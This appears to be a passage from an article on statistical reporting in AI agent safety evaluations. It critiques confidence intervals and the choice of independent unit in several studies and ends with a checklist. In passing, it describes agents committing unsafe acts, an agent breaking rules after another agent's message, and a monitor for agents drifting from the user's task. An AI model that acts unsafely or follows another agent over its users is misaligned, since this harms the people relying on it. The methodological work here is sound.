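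The same paper reports two other results with too much certainty. Without instructions or tool guides, five of the six models had no unsafe runs when they used the common agent software, and the paper gives their interval as 0% to 0%. A bootstrap always produces this interval when the data contain no unsafe runs. Observing none across 24 tasks shows only that fewer than 11.7% of such tasks would produce an unsafe act in five runs. The paper does not present these models as safe, because it also reports how often an agent finished a task safely. These agents almost never did, and their inability to do much also limited the harm they could do.

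The paper also calls tasks that involve several services more dangerous, with an unsafe rate 10.4 percentage points higher (p < 0.001). That p-value comes from a test across the 33 combinations of model and software, but every combination attempted the same tasks, and only seven of the safety tasks involved several services. The test shows that the gap on these tasks recurs with different agents, but it provides little evidence about new tasks of the same type. A single task on which agents always did harm would add 14 points to the average of seven, more than the whole gap. The researchers do caution that their multi-service tasks may simply be more complex. A report can use the right unit of analysis in its main table and the wrong one in an appendix, so it is worth checking each claim separately.

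### Twelve clusters and 240 comparisons

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) studied whether a message from one agent makes another agent break rules. A first group of agents works on a task and writes a recommendation. The experiment then freezes their work and branches, changing only the message to the last agent, which takes the action. That agent receives the real message, no message, or a neutral one in the same format. A program checks whether its action broke a rule.

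In teams of four, the acting agent broke a rule in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. These rates come from 48 task pairs, each tried five times with each of four models, for 960 matched comparisons. Zhu states that the repeats show how much the models' output varies but "do not constitute independent task samples", and clusters the intervals by task pair.

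A second experiment reversed the situation, so that the acting agent needed the message to complete the task safely. The message raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. The 240 matched comparisons came from only 12 task pairs, and Zhu warns that even cluster-adjusted intervals deserve caution with so few pairs. Zhu also reports two checks, one that leaves out one task pair at a time and one that randomly reverses the sign of each pair's effect, but notes that neither adds independent evidence.

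That caution is justified, though it matters more for the size of the effect than for its existence. With 12 clusters, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20 instead of 1.96, and the sign-reversal test can reach a p-value as low as 0.0005, so it can easily detect an effect that appears in every task. But 12 tasks are too few to show whether the gain on other tasks would be 74 points or 40. The tasks also come from five types of rule crossed with four kinds of office work, and tasks of one type may behave alike. Clustering by task pair does not account for that similarity if the aim is to predict the effect for new types of rule. Zhu avoids the problem by stating that the results do not estimate how often deployed agents fail.

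### When a report gives enough to check

Some reports let readers estimate the uncertainty themselves. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested a monitor that looks for agents drifting away from the task a user gave them. They scored whole transcripts, counting a harmless run as an error if the monitor raised an alarm at any step. Counting each step separately would have inflated the sample size. They also stated that their 248 transcripts come from only 80 source tasks. Each task has one harmless run and, on average, two altered versions, many of which share their opening steps with the harmless run.

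With its two larger language models, the monitor correctly passed at least 95.8% of harmless transcripts on every benchmark. That figure is consistent with 23 of 24 transcripts. If so, the false-alarm rate of 4.2% has a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.7% to 20%, which is a wide range for anyone deciding whether to use the monitor. The harmless transcripts all come from different source tasks, so this interval needs no correction for shared tasks, although an average over all 248 transcripts would. Readers can tell when the correction is needed only because He and colleagues reported the number of source tasks, which they did in one sentence.

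### A short checklist

Schessl ends with a checklist for papers that correlate turn-level metrics with labels. It includes the autocorrelation of both series and the share of each series' variation that lies between conversations. The list below is for safety evaluations more generally, and each item would have prevented or exposed a problem in one of the cases above.

1. **The claim.** Say whether the result describes these tasks or new tasks of the same kind. "Bootstrap sampling within problems" is right for one and wrong for the other.
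2. **The counts.** Give the number of steps, transcripts and tasks, and of any larger groups such as users, templates or source tasks. Say how much the largest one contributes.
3. **The independent unit.** Name it for every interval and p-value, including those in appendices. It should be the unit that a repeat of the evaluation would draw afresh.
4. **The bars.** Label them as one standard error or a 95% interval, and name the method.
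5. **The dependence.** Report an intraclass correlation from a pilot or from the data, so that others can plan their own tests.
6. **Clean records.** Replace an interval of 0% to 0% with an upper bound based on the number of tasks.
7. **Comparisons.** Subtract the two systems' results task by task, and adjust for the number of comparisons.
8. **Choices made late.** List the decisions taken after seeing results, and give the answer under the alternatives, as Schessl does with 46.2% and 36.1%.
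9. **The data.** Publish each task's number of runs and unsafe runs. With those, a reader can redo most of the analysis even if the transcripts must stay private.

A report could state most of this in two sentences, such as these for the running example: "The agent was unsafe at 200 of 10,000 steps (2%) across 40 tasks with five runs each. The 95% interval for the rate on new tasks of this kind is 0.75% to 3.25%, with standard errors clustered by task."
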